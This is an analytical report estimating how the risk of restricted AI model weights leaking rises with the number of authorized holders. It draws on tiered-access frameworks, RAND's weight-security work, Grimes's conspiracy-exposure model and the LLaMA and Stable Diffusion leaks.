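# How leak probability grows with the number of authorized holders of restricted AI model weights

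## What it means to hold restricted weights, and the basic leak arithmetic

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the file of weights and the model's code can run the model and modify it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and others never let the file leave their own servers. Some proposals would give the weights of risky models only to researchers who have passed a check, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places such access between fully closed and fully open release. Each person who receives the file can publish it, misplace it or have it stolen, and a single copy on the open internet permanently ends the restriction. The risk grows with the number of people who have the file, and elementary probability gives a first estimate of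 how fast.

### Why a copy amounts to the whole model

Someone who obtains a large model's weights avoids the cost of training it and pays only to run it, which is much cheaper. A report on protecting weights from theft by the research organization RAND (2024) cited training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Running the model also requires its architecture, meaning the layout of the network, but RAND thought an attacker might infer this from the weights.

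The same holds for the specialised models that biologists use to predict or design proteins and genomes. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) compare what people can do with each component of such a model. The code alone shows how the developers built the model, which may be enough for a journal's reviewers. With the code and the training data, a competent user can make an equivalent model but must pay for another training run. Anyone with the code and the weights has the finished model, and can run, adapt and share it and remove any safeguards the developer built in.

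Copying the file takes almost no effort, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. The original stays where it was, so the owner may never notice a theft. RAND estimated that the largest models took up terabytes, which makes an unauthorized transfer easier to spot or block. But a thief can copy much less than that. According to RAND, models still perform decently with only four bits per weight, and for some designs even a quarter of the weights might carry dangerous capabilities. Many scientific models are far smaller to begin with.

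In one respect, weights are easier to guard than most secrets. RAND, in a later report on algorithmic insights (the know-how behind a model), observes that a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, while know-how exists in documents, conversations and people's heads. Nobody can memorize a model's weights, so a person endangers them only if they, or someone using their access, can reach the file.

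### What a vetted-researcher tier looks like

In this report, a tier is a class of restricted models whose weights only approved people or organizations may receive. The clearest current example is Carter and Butchello's framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit working on nuclear and biological threats. The framework sorts biological AI tools into four levels of risk and distinguishes between handing over the full model and hosted access, in which people use the model on its owner's servers without receiving the weights.

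| Risk level | Example | Who may receive the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Broad protein or genome model without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that escape existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to access the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
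| 4 (high) | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to access the tool |

Carter and Butchello would release everything openly only at level 1. At each higher level, hosted access requires the checks that full release would require one level down, because a host can monitor use and refuse suspicious requests. At level 2, an institutional email address may be enough. At level 3, the developer might hold a video call or inspect a government identity card, and look for publications or other signs that the applicant belongs to the scientific community. Level 4 adds a review of the project, for instance through its grant documents or a call to a colleague who knows the plans.

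The licence also differs by level. Recipients of a level 2 model may pass it on to other legitimate users, so the developer can lose track of who has it even if everyone obeys the rules. For levels 3 and 4, the licence should forbid further sharing, and Carter and Butchello suggest asking for a signature instead of a click. As a technical alternative, they mention a protected environment where researchers can work with the weights but cannot download them.

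None of this is settled practice yet. A month after the framework came out, Yassif wrote that NTI's next steps would be to define the risk tiers clearly and build a demonstration platform with partners. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is working on managed access for its own biological AI system. CEPI says a key challenge is ensuring that all responsible users, anywhere in the world, can get the data and tools they need. Carter and Butchello make equitable access one of their two central principles. These are good aims, and they all increase the number of recipients. The framework sets conditions that each user must meet but doesn't limit how many users can qualify.

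### Holders and approved recipients

A holder is anyone who can copy the weights, whether or not that person is on the approval list. Leak risk depends on N, the number of holders at a given time.

A professor approved to download a model might put the file on the department's computing cluster, which has the processors needed to run it. Two or three doctoral students might also need the model for their experiments. The cluster's administrators can read every file on it, and a nightly backup copies the weights to another storage system, which has its own administrators. Although the developer approved only one person, perhaps half a dozen people now have access to the weights, and the developer doesn't know who most of them are.

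RAND warns that extra copies could build up inside an AI company in much the same way. Its list of ways to steal weights includes taking them from backups, from working copies that research teams make for themselves, and from forgotten files left over from training. Experts also told RAND that people in operations or even the legal department may have "break glass" access, which lets them reach encryption keys and other secrets in an emergency. Stray copies do get lost. In one case RAND cites, a thief stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop, which held personal records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel.

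The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how small N should be. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company aggressively cuts the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. For a system that should withstand criminal groups and disloyal employees, RAND suggested that no more than 20 people be able to make copies. It allowed up to 50 to work with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 100 to run their own programs on them through a channel too narrow to let the file out. At that level of security, even authorized users cannot read the weights directly outside the isolated network, because reading a file is practically the same as copying it. A tier that lets outside laboratories download weights lacks this protection.

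Hosted access keeps N low because a user who only sends queries does not hold the weights, so the holders are the host's own staff. However, an attacker might reconstruct a model from its answers. Some of RAND's experts thought this was very easy, while others thought it was obviously infeasible.

### How weights get out

A leak is any event that puts a usable copy of the weights outside the authorized group, whether by deliberate release, accident or theft from a holder.

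Deliberate release includes posting the weights on principle, selling them, and handing them over under blackmail. It also includes sending a copy to an unapproved colleague, even if the researcher who sends it sees no harm in doing so. RAND's experts disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders are a significant one.

Leaks can also be accidental. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and backups of employees' workstations, through an access token that opened more of its storage than intended. RAND describes this case and cites a collection of more than 20,000 reported US data breaches. In over 11% of them, the organization disclosed the information unintentionally.

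Weights can be stolen from a holder who is honest and fairly careful. The breach of the password manager LastPass began on an employee's home computer, where attackers exploited a flaw in a media program whose maker had published a fix more than two years earlier. They captured a password by recording the employee's keystrokes and used it to reach the company's sensitive data. This employee would have passed checks on identity and purpose, such as those in the NTI framework. Vetting works mainly against deliberate release. It does much less about misconfigured storage and unpatched software, and every additional holder brings some of both.

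A recent parallel in health research is UK Biobank, which holds volunteers' medical and genetic data and has an access committee that checks that applicants are bona fide researchers. In April 2026, reports still emerged that participants' data, without names, was on sale on commercial platforms abroad. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, takes the incident as evidence that review before access is not enough and that oversight must continue for as long as people have the data.

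### The independent model

The simplest way to connect leak risk with N is to treat every holder as a separate and equal hazard. Let p be the per-holder leak rate, the probability that one holder causes a leak in one year, by whichever route. The probability that this holder gets through the year without a leak is 1 − p. If holders are independent of one another, the probability that two of them both get through it is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and for N holders

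P(no leak in one year) = (1 − p)^N

Over T years each holder has to get through T separate years, so the exponent becomes N × T. The probability of at least one leak is whatever remains:

P(at least one leak in T years) = 1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

The product NT is a number of holder-years, one holder-year being one person's access for one year. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p, which leads to a handier form:

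P(at least one leak in T years) ≈ 1 − exp(−pNT)

Take p = 0.1%, or one leak per thousand holder-years. The value is purely illustrative.

| Holders (N) | Expected leaks in one year | Chance of at least one leak in one year | Chance of at least one leak in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 99% |

While the risk is small, it is almost proportional to N, so going from 10 holders to 100 raises it nearly tenfold. Multiplying p, N and T then gives a good estimate, which is about 5% too high when the product is 0.1. At higher values, the risk grows more slowly than N, and going from 100 holders to 1,000 multiplies the one-year risk by less than seven. This slowdown is not reassuring for the operator, because the thousandth holder is just as likely to leak the file as the tenth. The thousandth adds less to the total risk only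 because someone else has probably leaked the file already.

Undercounting holders can make the estimated leak risk far too low. Suppose an operator approves 30 researchers, and each brings in three students and two administrators. The operator would estimate a one-year risk of 3.0% from the approval list, but the risk with all 180 holders is 16.5%.

The formula also runs backwards. An operator can first choose a leak tolerance, the highest probability of a leak that is acceptable over the whole period, and then ask how many holders fit under it. Setting 1 − exp(−pNT) equal to the tolerance and solving for N gives

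N ≤ −ln(1 − tolerance) / (pT)

For a tolerance of 5%, the numerator is 0.0513. At a leak rate of p = 0.1% per holder per year, the limit is 51 holders for T = 1 year or 10 holders for T = 5 years, because the tolerance allows about 51 holder-years in total, whether many people hold the weights briefly or a few hold them for longer. The limit is just as sensitive to p. At p = 1%, the same tolerance allows five holders for one year.

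T is the protection period, the number of years the weights need to stay contained. It can be short, because a leak adds little risk once anyone can download another model with the same capabilities. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. That would suggest a T of two years or less for a general-purpose model. A pathogen model trained on unpublished laboratory results could need longer protection, since a rival developer would have to repeat the experiments first.

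### Why one leak is the thing to count

A company that worries about stolen passwords can reasonably count incidents. An administrator ends the damage from each theft by resetting the password, so ten thefts cause roughly ten times as much trouble as one. The right measure for such recoverable losses is the expected number of incidents, pNT, which grows linearly with N.

Weights are different because nobody can reset them. A developer that hosts a model can monitor its use, limit or cut off a user's access, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that the developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published deliberately. People download the model more than three million times a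 month from the repository Hugging Face, and OpenAI could not take it back. A leak can put a model in the same position without its developer's consent, as happened with Meta's language model LLaMA in 2023.

Nearly all the harm comes from the first public copy, so the expected loss is the harm from one leak multiplied by the probability that at least one occurs. With 10 holders, that probability (1.0%) is practically the same number as the expected number of leaks per year (0.01), so it hardly matters which measure the operator uses. With 1,000 holders, the two measures differ. The expected number is one leak a year, but there is a 37% chance of no leak and a 26% chance of two or more. Years with several leaks and years with none would balance out for passwords, but for weights the extra leaks change little, and what matters is the 37% chance of avoiding a leak altogether.

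This treats every leak as public, which is somewhat pessimistic. An intelligence service that steals a model may well keep it to itself, and a later posting on the open internet would then do further harm. But the developer would rarely know which kind of leak had occurred, or whether one had occurred at all.

### What the model assumes

The arithmetic assumes that every holder has the same p, that holders leak independently, and that N stays constant for the whole period. The first and last assumptions are mostly for convenience. If some laboratories are more careless than others, the operator can replace pN with the sum of the individual rates, and if students come and go, it can add up the actual holder-years. Independence is harder to drop. A flaw in the server that distributes the weights, for example, threatens every copy at once, and that risk exists even with a single holder.

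## Grimes's model of how long a group keeps a secret

The independent model needs a value for p, which nobody has measured for model weights. The best-known attempt to estimate this kind of risk comes from research on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asked how long a group could hide a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer before one member revealed it. Within three days of the paper's publication in PLOS ONE, a reader found a mathematical error. Philosophers later raised more serious objections to the data.

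### The formula

Grimes defines p as the probability that one conspirator exposes the secret in a given year, whether by blowing the whistle or by making a slip. He leaves out discovery by outsiders. As in the independent model, the probability that at least one of N conspirators exposes the secret in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses this as the average number of exposures per year and assumes that exposures arrive at random at that rate (a Poisson process, the usual model for rare, unconnected events). The probability L that the secret has come out within t years is then

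L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

When pN is small, this nearly equals the independent model's 1 − exp(−pNt). The new part of the paper is the estimate of p.

Grimes took p from secrets that had already come out, where he could find a rough headcount and duration. He needed one more assumption, which was that the probability of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time exposure happened. Setting L to 0.5 and solving for p gives

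p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N)

### Three secrets that came out

All three of Grimes's cases are scandals at US government agencies. PRISM was a secret National Security Agency (NSA) programme for collecting internet users' data. The contractor Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013, after about six years. Grimes had no figure for how many people knew about it, so he counted the agency's entire staff.

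In the Tuskegee study, which began in 1932, the US Public Health Service observed black men with syphilis in Alabama. It withheld penicillin from them even after doctors knew that it cured the disease. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, brought the study to public attention in 1972. Grimes measured the secret's duration from 1947 because he considered the study unethical only once penicillin was available. For N, he used the service's modern total of 6,700 officers because historical figures were hard to find.

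The third case is the FBI's forensic laboratory. From 1992 Frederic Whitehurst, an employee there, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about unsound tests, and in 1998 he exposed the problem publicly. Only 28 analysts did the microscopic hair comparisons at the centre of the scandal, but Whitehurst's complaints covered the whole department, so Grimes used a modern forensic staff of 500 as the size of the group.

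| Case | People counted | Years to exposure | Person-years | p (per million per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 180,000 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 167,500 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 3,000 | 245 |

The PRISM figure is easy to check by hand. Dividing ln 2 (0.6931) by 6 years gives 0.1155, the chance of exposure in one year, so the chance that all 30,000 people keep quiet for a year is 0.8845. The natural logarithm of 0.8845 is −0.1228, and dividing that by 30,000 gives −0.00000409 per person. For numbers this small, p is the same figure without the minus sign, or 4.09 per million.

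A quicker method is to divide 0.69 by the number of person-years, which gives 3.85 per million for PRISM. The first two estimates agree closely because the NSA's payroll times 6 years happens to be close to the modern Public Health Service's staff times 25 years. If Grimes had counted the FBI secret from 1932, when the laboratory was founded, as he considered doing, his third estimate would have dropped from 245 to 21 per million.

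### How many people could keep a secret

Grimes used the lowest of the three rates to calculate how large a conspiracy could be while keeping its risk of exposure below 5%. The middle column below gives his answers for five years and longer. The two-year row applies the same formula to a shorter period, and the last column applies it to the FBI rate.

| Years | Most people at the PRISM rate | Most people at the FBI rate |
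|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,352 | 106 |
| 5 | 2,521 | 42 |
| 10 | 1,257 | 21 |
| 25 | 502 | 8 |
| 100 | 125 | 2 |

(Grimes's own table has 2,531 for five years, but his text has 2,521, which is what the formula gives.)

The middle column is not a list of safe sizes for a tier. Grimes wanted to show that large conspiracies fail even on assumptions that favour the conspirators, so he chose high headcounts and used the lowest of his three values of p. That was cautious for his purpose, but the operator of a tier needs to err towards a high p, because an estimate that is too low lets in too many holders. For a thousand people, the formula gives a 2% chance of exposing a secret within five years at the PRISM rate and a 66% chance at the FBI rate.

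### Errors in the mathematics

Grimes also applied the model to one-off events that need no upkeep, where the group shrinks as its members die. He put the number of people still alive at time t into the formula, as if the group had been that small from the beginning. In one example, with 5,000 conspirators, a p of five per million and a group that halves every ten years, his curve for the chance of exposure rises to 12% after 14 years and then falls. But the chance that a secret has come out by a given date cannot fall over time, because a secret that has come out stays out.

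On the journal's website, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared the falling curves to dead patients who come back to life if you wait long enough. Grimes conceded the point within two hours. The fix came in March, when Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, added up the risk over the whole period:

L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ (1 − (1 − p)^N(s)) ds)

Here N(s) is the size of the group at each moment s. With this correction, the halving group's risk is about 20% after 14 years and levels off near 30%. The correction also applies to a tier whose membership shrinks. A researcher who leaves and deletes the weights adds no further risk, but the holder-years already accumulated still count. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, also doubted that even death removes a person from the calculation, because lost papers turn up in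 attics. A forgotten hard drive containing the weights could turn up the same way.

The results for groups of constant size, including the limits above, did not change. Participants in the discussion that nmrqip had started disagreed about whether much was left of the paper. Robbins argued that the remainder was a standard probability curve with numbers from three cases plugged in, one of them more than 50 times the other two. The economist Richard Tol thought three observations were too few to support any conclusion. Chris Bauch, the editor who had handled the paper, replied that nobody had applied this mathematics to conspiracies before, and that three estimates of p were better than none. Bauch's defence is reasonable for a rough argument against a moon-landing hoax involving hundreds of thousands of people, but it is weaker when someone has to choose between admitting 42 people and admitting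 2,500.

The corrected formula has another flaw. Grimes uses a probability, 1 − (1 − p)^N, as the yearly rate of exposure. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the formula allows at most one expected exposure a year, however many people know the secret. A 95% risk requires three expected exposures, so under this formula no group can reach it in less than three years. For the moon landing, Grimes counted the 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak in 1965 and got 3.68 years. With the exact rate, pN, those people would produce 1.68 expected exposures a year and reach a 95% risk after about 1.8 years.

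*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) ran the same model in weeks instead of years, which raised the ceiling from one exposure a year to one a week. A conspiracy of 886,640 drug-company employees reached a 95% chance of exposure in 45 weeks. The 2016 version would have put this at about three years, with practically the same p. The ceiling hardly matters for groups the size of a plausible tier, where using the exact rate lowers the five-year limit from 2,521 people to 2,508.

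### Who knew, and which secrets are missing

The headcounts are a far bigger problem. In the two six-year cases, the five-year limit is 8.4% of the number of people Grimes counted, so 30,000 people give a limit of about 2,520 and 500 give 42. If only the 28 hair analysts had known the FBI's secret, the limit would be two people. Robbins pointed out that PRISM might have involved only hundreds of people, or even tens. With 300, the limit would be 25.

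Grimes acknowledged this, writing that far fewer than 30,000 people probably knew about PRISM and that he chose the total to get the lowest possible p. But the result is hard to believe, because at 4.09 per million per year, one person would keep a secret for an average of about 245,000 years. Robbins objected that people are not that discreet, as the existence of the word "gossip" shows.

Defining the right N is difficult even in principle. Dentith, in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, observes that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Whitehurst, for instance, uncovered bad work he had taken no part in. Dentith concludes that the cases do not measure conspirators giving themselves away, which is what Grimes wanted to measure. Hagen, in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (*Episteme*, 2022), thinks this goes slightly too far, since all three men worked inside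 or for the institutions concerned. For Hagen, the relevant group is everyone in a position to find out. That group can be larger than the conspiracy and much smaller than the full staff, and Hagen doubts that anyone could count it.

In 2021 Grimes responded to the criticism that he counts too many people by arguing that a scientific fraud cannot stay inside a small group, because other scientists check the results and would have to join the cover-up. This may justify a large N for a hoax about a virus whose genome anyone can examine. It doesn't justify one for PRISM, the source of his p, because most NSA employees had no occasion to check what their colleagues were doing.

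Holders of weights are easier to count, because an operator can at least try to list them from access permissions.

Hagen also disputes the dates, counting 40 years of concealment instead of 25 because the men in the Tuskegee study never gave informed consent and the doctors deceived them from the start. That lowers p to 2.6 per million and raises the five-year limit to about 3,950. Hagen further concludes that once a secret shared by 6,700 people has lasted four decades, nobody can dismiss another of similar size and age. This is a fair reply to Grimes's claim that conspiracies of a thousand or more people quickly become untenable. It is a weaker objection to the formula, which gives 6,700 people about a one-in-three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years even at the PRISM rate.

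A deeper problem is that all three secrets in the sample came out. Nobody can list the secrets that were kept, and leaving them out exaggerates the leak rate. Suppose 100 agencies each have a secret that 1,000 people know, and after six years ten of the secrets have come out, all near the end of the period. That is ten leaks in 600,000 person-years, so the true rate is about 17 per million person-years. A researcher who sees only the ten exposed secrets and applies Grimes's method to any of them will get 123 per million, more than seven times the true rate.

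Adding more exposed secrets would not improve the estimate of p. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, argues that some secrets may survive because the group punishes traitors more harshly or chooses more carefully whom to tell. If so, even a large collection of exposed secrets would include only the less strict groups. Ross sees no practical way to measure p for groups whose secrets survive.

Grimes acknowledged that his sample might make p too high, but he thought his generous headcounts more than offset this. He added that even small conspiracies such as Watergate had come out quickly. But Watergate is also an exposed secret, so it has the same defect as the other three. Leaving out the successful secrets raises p, while counting the whole payroll lowers it. Nobody can tell which error is larger without knowing how many secrets survived or how many people knew the exposed ones.

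Even with an exact headcount, estimates of p would be very uncertain because chance affects when a secret comes out. Grimes calls his values of p lower bounds because he assumes that L had reached at least 50% at exposure. But under his model, half of all secrets come out before L reaches 50%, and for those the method overestimates p. A single exposure after 180,000 person-years is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate from about 0.14 to 20 leaks per million person-years.

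### How weights differ from secrets

Grimes assumes that one leak is enough to end a conspiracy, but Hagen uses Grimes's own cases to show that it often isn't. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged that his employer was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also spoke out. The press and Congress took some notice, but little changed until Snowden produced proof. The Public Health Service published its Tuskegee results in medical journals, and nothing happened when a group of African American professionals sent an editorial about the study to two national newspapers. Ross makes the same point with the example of a drunk conspirator who confesses to a stranger in a bar and probably isn't believed.

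Anyone who downloads a file of weights can run the model and see whether it works, regardless of the leaker's credibility or any denial from the developer. Grimes's assumption therefore fits weights better than it fits the secrets he had in mind. But his rates come from disclosures that convinced the public, and they leave out people who talked without effect, even though an equivalent leak of weights would have ended the secret.

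Other differences make weights easier to keep secret. A careless remark can expose a plot, but it does not release a model file. All three of Grimes's secrets also concerned wrongdoing, which gave conscientious insiders a reason to speak that someone with a licensed protein model usually lacks.

Grimes counts only exposure from within, and he notes that discovery by outsiders would add to the risk. For weights, p also includes theft by outsiders, and his three cases give no information about how often that succeeds.

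Ross argues that p doesn't stay the same from year to year, because someone who has kept a secret for a long time will probably go on keeping it. Suppose one holder in a hundred is reckless enough to have a 10% chance of leaking each year, and the others never leak. The average p is 0.1% at first. After ten years without a leak, the remaining holders are less likely to include a reckless one, and the average has fallen to about 0.035%. A tier that constantly replaces its holders loses this benefit, even if N never changes.

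The missing cases of kept secrets are easier to find for model weights than for conspiracies, because a developer that shares a restricted model with researchers usually announces it. An investigator can look for programmes with no known leak and add their holder-years to the total. Such a programme would still look safer than it was if a thief kept quiet about a stolen copy.

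## LLaMA and Stable Diffusion: weights that leaked from researcher programmes

Model weights that developers have shared give more direct evidence about leak rates than political secrets do. The best-known leak from a programme for approved researchers is that of Meta's language model LLaMA. Meta began taking applications for the weights in February 2023, and someone made them public a week later. Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion had leaked in much the same way about six months earlier, and a later version leaked in the summer of 2023.

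### LLaMA's first week

Meta was cautious with LLaMA because an earlier model had embarrassed it. In November 2022 it let the public try Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts. Galactica invented research papers on subjects such as the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days of criticism. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) recounts that the company then required researchers to apply for access to LLaMA and offered no commercial licence.

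LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). On 24 February 2023, Meta announced in *Introducing LLaMA* that it would grant access case by case to academic researchers, people affiliated with government or civil society organizations, and industrial research laboratories around the world. It wanted outsiders who could not afford to train such a model to study its faults, including bias and false statements. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Senate Intelligence Committee (2023) that Meta had "vetted the people who could download the model". He did not describe the checks, beyond saying that the company reserved the model for researchers and academics.

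On Friday 3 March, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent of the files. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of it on to others, so the owner has no central server to shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that someone then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* took this as mockery of the application process. According to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, machine-learning engineer Matthew Di Ferrante confirmed that the files matched the official release.

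The most informative account of the leak comes from Shawn Presser (writing as shawwn, 2023), an independent AI researcher who helped spread the files. While downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours, Presser looked through the pieces that had already arrived and found the download link that Meta had sent to an approved applicant. The link still worked, and Presser used it to download the files from Meta's own servers at 220 megabytes a second.

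Presser concluded that the leaker was an approved outsider, not a Meta employee, and had included the link by accident. This is plausible, but the link shows only whose access the copy came from. The applicant might have posted the torrent, given the link to a friend who did, or had the link stolen. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the leak's origin, and the leaker's motive is unknown. The proposed edit on GitHub reads like a prank, but the leaker may not have written it.

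The link was also a weakness because it worked for anyone who had it, so an approved researcher could give away the whole model by forwarding it. Presser thought Meta could easily match the link to the person it had approved, which would make the link an accidental fingerprint, a mark that ties a leaked copy to its recipient. This did not stop the leak, perhaps because the leaker had not noticed that the link could identify them.

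Meta neither confirmed nor denied the leak. It told VICE that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). On 6 March, the company said it would keep sharing its models with approved researchers (Nellis, 2023, *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims*).

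### What Meta could take back

Presser publicized the working link, and Meta disabled it within two hours, but this did not affect the files Presser had already downloaded. About 90 minutes after deciding to replace the link, Presser had put a complete copy on another company's servers and posted a script that downloaded it from there. The announcement had more than 140,000 views by 6 March, and Presser assumed that thousands of people had used the script.

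The company also sent takedown requests to websites. VICE found one repository (a project's files on a code-sharing site) already offline in the week after the leak. On 20 March an agent acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about the repository that held Presser's download instructions. Other users had already copied that repository so many times that GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories. The notice presumably made the weights harder for a casual visitor to find, but it did not remove the torrent or the copies on people's own computers. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, later told Goldman that the attempt to keep the model restricted had felt "a bit like Swiss cheese".

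Meanwhile, the leaked file became more useful. On 8 March The Verge quoted Stella Biderman, director of the AI research group EleutherAI, who expected computing power to be the main constraint because most people did not own hardware that could run the largest version. Two days later Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, which largely removed that constraint for the smaller versions. It stores each parameter in four bits, so LLaMA can run on an ordinary laptop. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, reports that this shrank the 7-billion-parameter version to 4 gigabytes and the 13-billion-parameter version to just under 8. Willison ran both on a laptop within a day. According to Meta, the larger of the two outperformed OpenAI's much bigger GPT-3 on most tests.

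More tools arrived almost daily, and Willison (2023) logged them in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*.

| Date (2023) | Days after the torrent | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 7 | llama.cpp runs LLaMA on a laptop |
| 11–12 March | 8–9 | LLaMA runs on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap small computer, at 10 seconds per token |
| 12 March | 9 | A new tool, Dalai, installs and starts LLaMA with two short commands |
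| 13 March | 10 | LLaMA runs on a phone at 26 seconds per token; Stanford researchers release Alpaca |
| 14 March | 11 | An older phone reaches one second per token |
| 20 March | 17 | Meta sends its copyright notice to GitHub |
| 6 June | 95 | Two US senators write to Meta about the leak |
| 18 July | 137 | Meta publishes the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download |

Alpaca was the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA further trained on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. *Monday, 13th March 2023* (Willison, 2023) quotes its Stanford developers, who found that it behaved much like one of OpenAI's commercial models and that others could reproduce it for less than $600. A week earlier, Presser had guessed that a research group would need a year or two to turn LLaMA into something like ChatGPT. The Stanford team may well have received the weights from Meta with permission, so Alpaca is not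 necessarily a product of the leak. But once the recipe was public, anyone with a leaked copy could follow it. An operator estimating what a leak would make possible therefore has to allow for tools that don't exist yet.

Meta's licence still applied, and Willison thought it would keep people from building commercial products on LLaMA, but it could not stop anyone willing to ignore it. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", relatively closed to the general public but open to every malicious person who looked for it.

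Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta in June and called the leak regrettable but predictable (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what safeguards it had used against public release, and whether it had considered hosted access instead.

By then Meta's managers were debating whether to restrict the next model at all. LeCun told Goldman that the demand for the leaked weights had surprised them, and that people were writing to say Meta had to release such models openly. Less than five months after announcing LLaMA, the company published Llama 2 for research and commercial use. Nobody can know whether it would have done so without the leak. Keeping the original weights private would have achieved little after Llama 2 came out in July.

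### Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9

Stable Diffusion generates images from written descriptions. Stability AI began giving the model's weights to researchers on 10 August 2022 and published them for everyone on 22 August. When it opened the researcher stage, the company said in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* that a public release would follow soon.

Stable Diffusion's weights reportedly reached 4chan before the public release date, and users there made pornographic fakes of celebrities with them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates this to 17 August, based on a single news article. If the date is right, the restriction failed about a week after it began and five days before it was due to end. The same users could have made the same pictures with the official release the following week.

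Researchers with early access to Stable Diffusion had less reason to keep the weights private because a public release was already planned. Refusing to share them with a friend protected only a few days of exclusivity, and a researcher could reasonably think that sharing them would do no great harm. The leak is therefore weak evidence of how the same people would have treated weights that were supposed to stay restricted for years.

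Hosted access had already worked on a much larger scale before the researcher stage. More than 10,000 testers were using Stability AI's model to make 1.7 million images a day, and they could not leak the weights because they did not have them.

In June 2023, Stability AI again gave researchers early access, this time to a larger image model called SDXL 0.9. Researchers had to apply for the weights and accept a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. The weights leaked within weeks, before the company published version 1.0 in late July. As before, the holders knew that a public version was coming. The company repeated an arrangement that had failed the year before, which suggests that it did not consider an early leak very harmful.

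### A leak rate from LLaMA

LLaMA is the most useful of the three cases for estimating p, the per-holder leak rate, because its holders had no promise of an imminent public release. The date of the leak is known, but Meta did not give the number of holders in its announcement or in its statement about the leak. The calculation here therefore assumes 1,000 holders and then varies that number.

It also needs Grimes's assumption that the leak happened when its probability had reached one half. With N = 1,000 and T = 7/365 of a year, the independent model gives

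p ≈ ln 2 / (NT) = 0.693 / (1,000 × 7/365) = 0.036

That is about 3.6% per holder per year, nearly 150 times the highest of Grimes's three rates, which he calculated for the FBI laboratory.

The result is inversely proportional to the assumed headcount. The last column of the table shows how many people could hold the weights for a year if the operator accepts a 5% risk of a leak.

| Assumed holders of LLaMA | Leaks per 1,000 holder-years | Most holders for one year at 5% risk |
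|---|---|---|
| 100 | 361 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 12 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 | 14 |

The limit is about 0.14% of the assumed headcount, so any error in N changes the limit by the same proportion. Even the bottom row would allow only a small tier. Taken literally, the LLaMA rate rules out giving weights to researchers on any useful scale.

There are good reasons not to take the estimate literally. Even if exactly 1,000 people held the weights from the first day, a single leak after seven days is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with anything from about 1.3 to 190 leaks per 1,000 holder-years. Meta also had to approve the holders, so there cannot have been 1,000 from the start. If approvals rose steadily from zero to 1,000 over the week, the holders accumulated half as many holder-years, and the estimate doubles to 7.2%. Counting colleagues and administrators who could reach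 an approved researcher's copy lowers the estimate, because they increase the true N.

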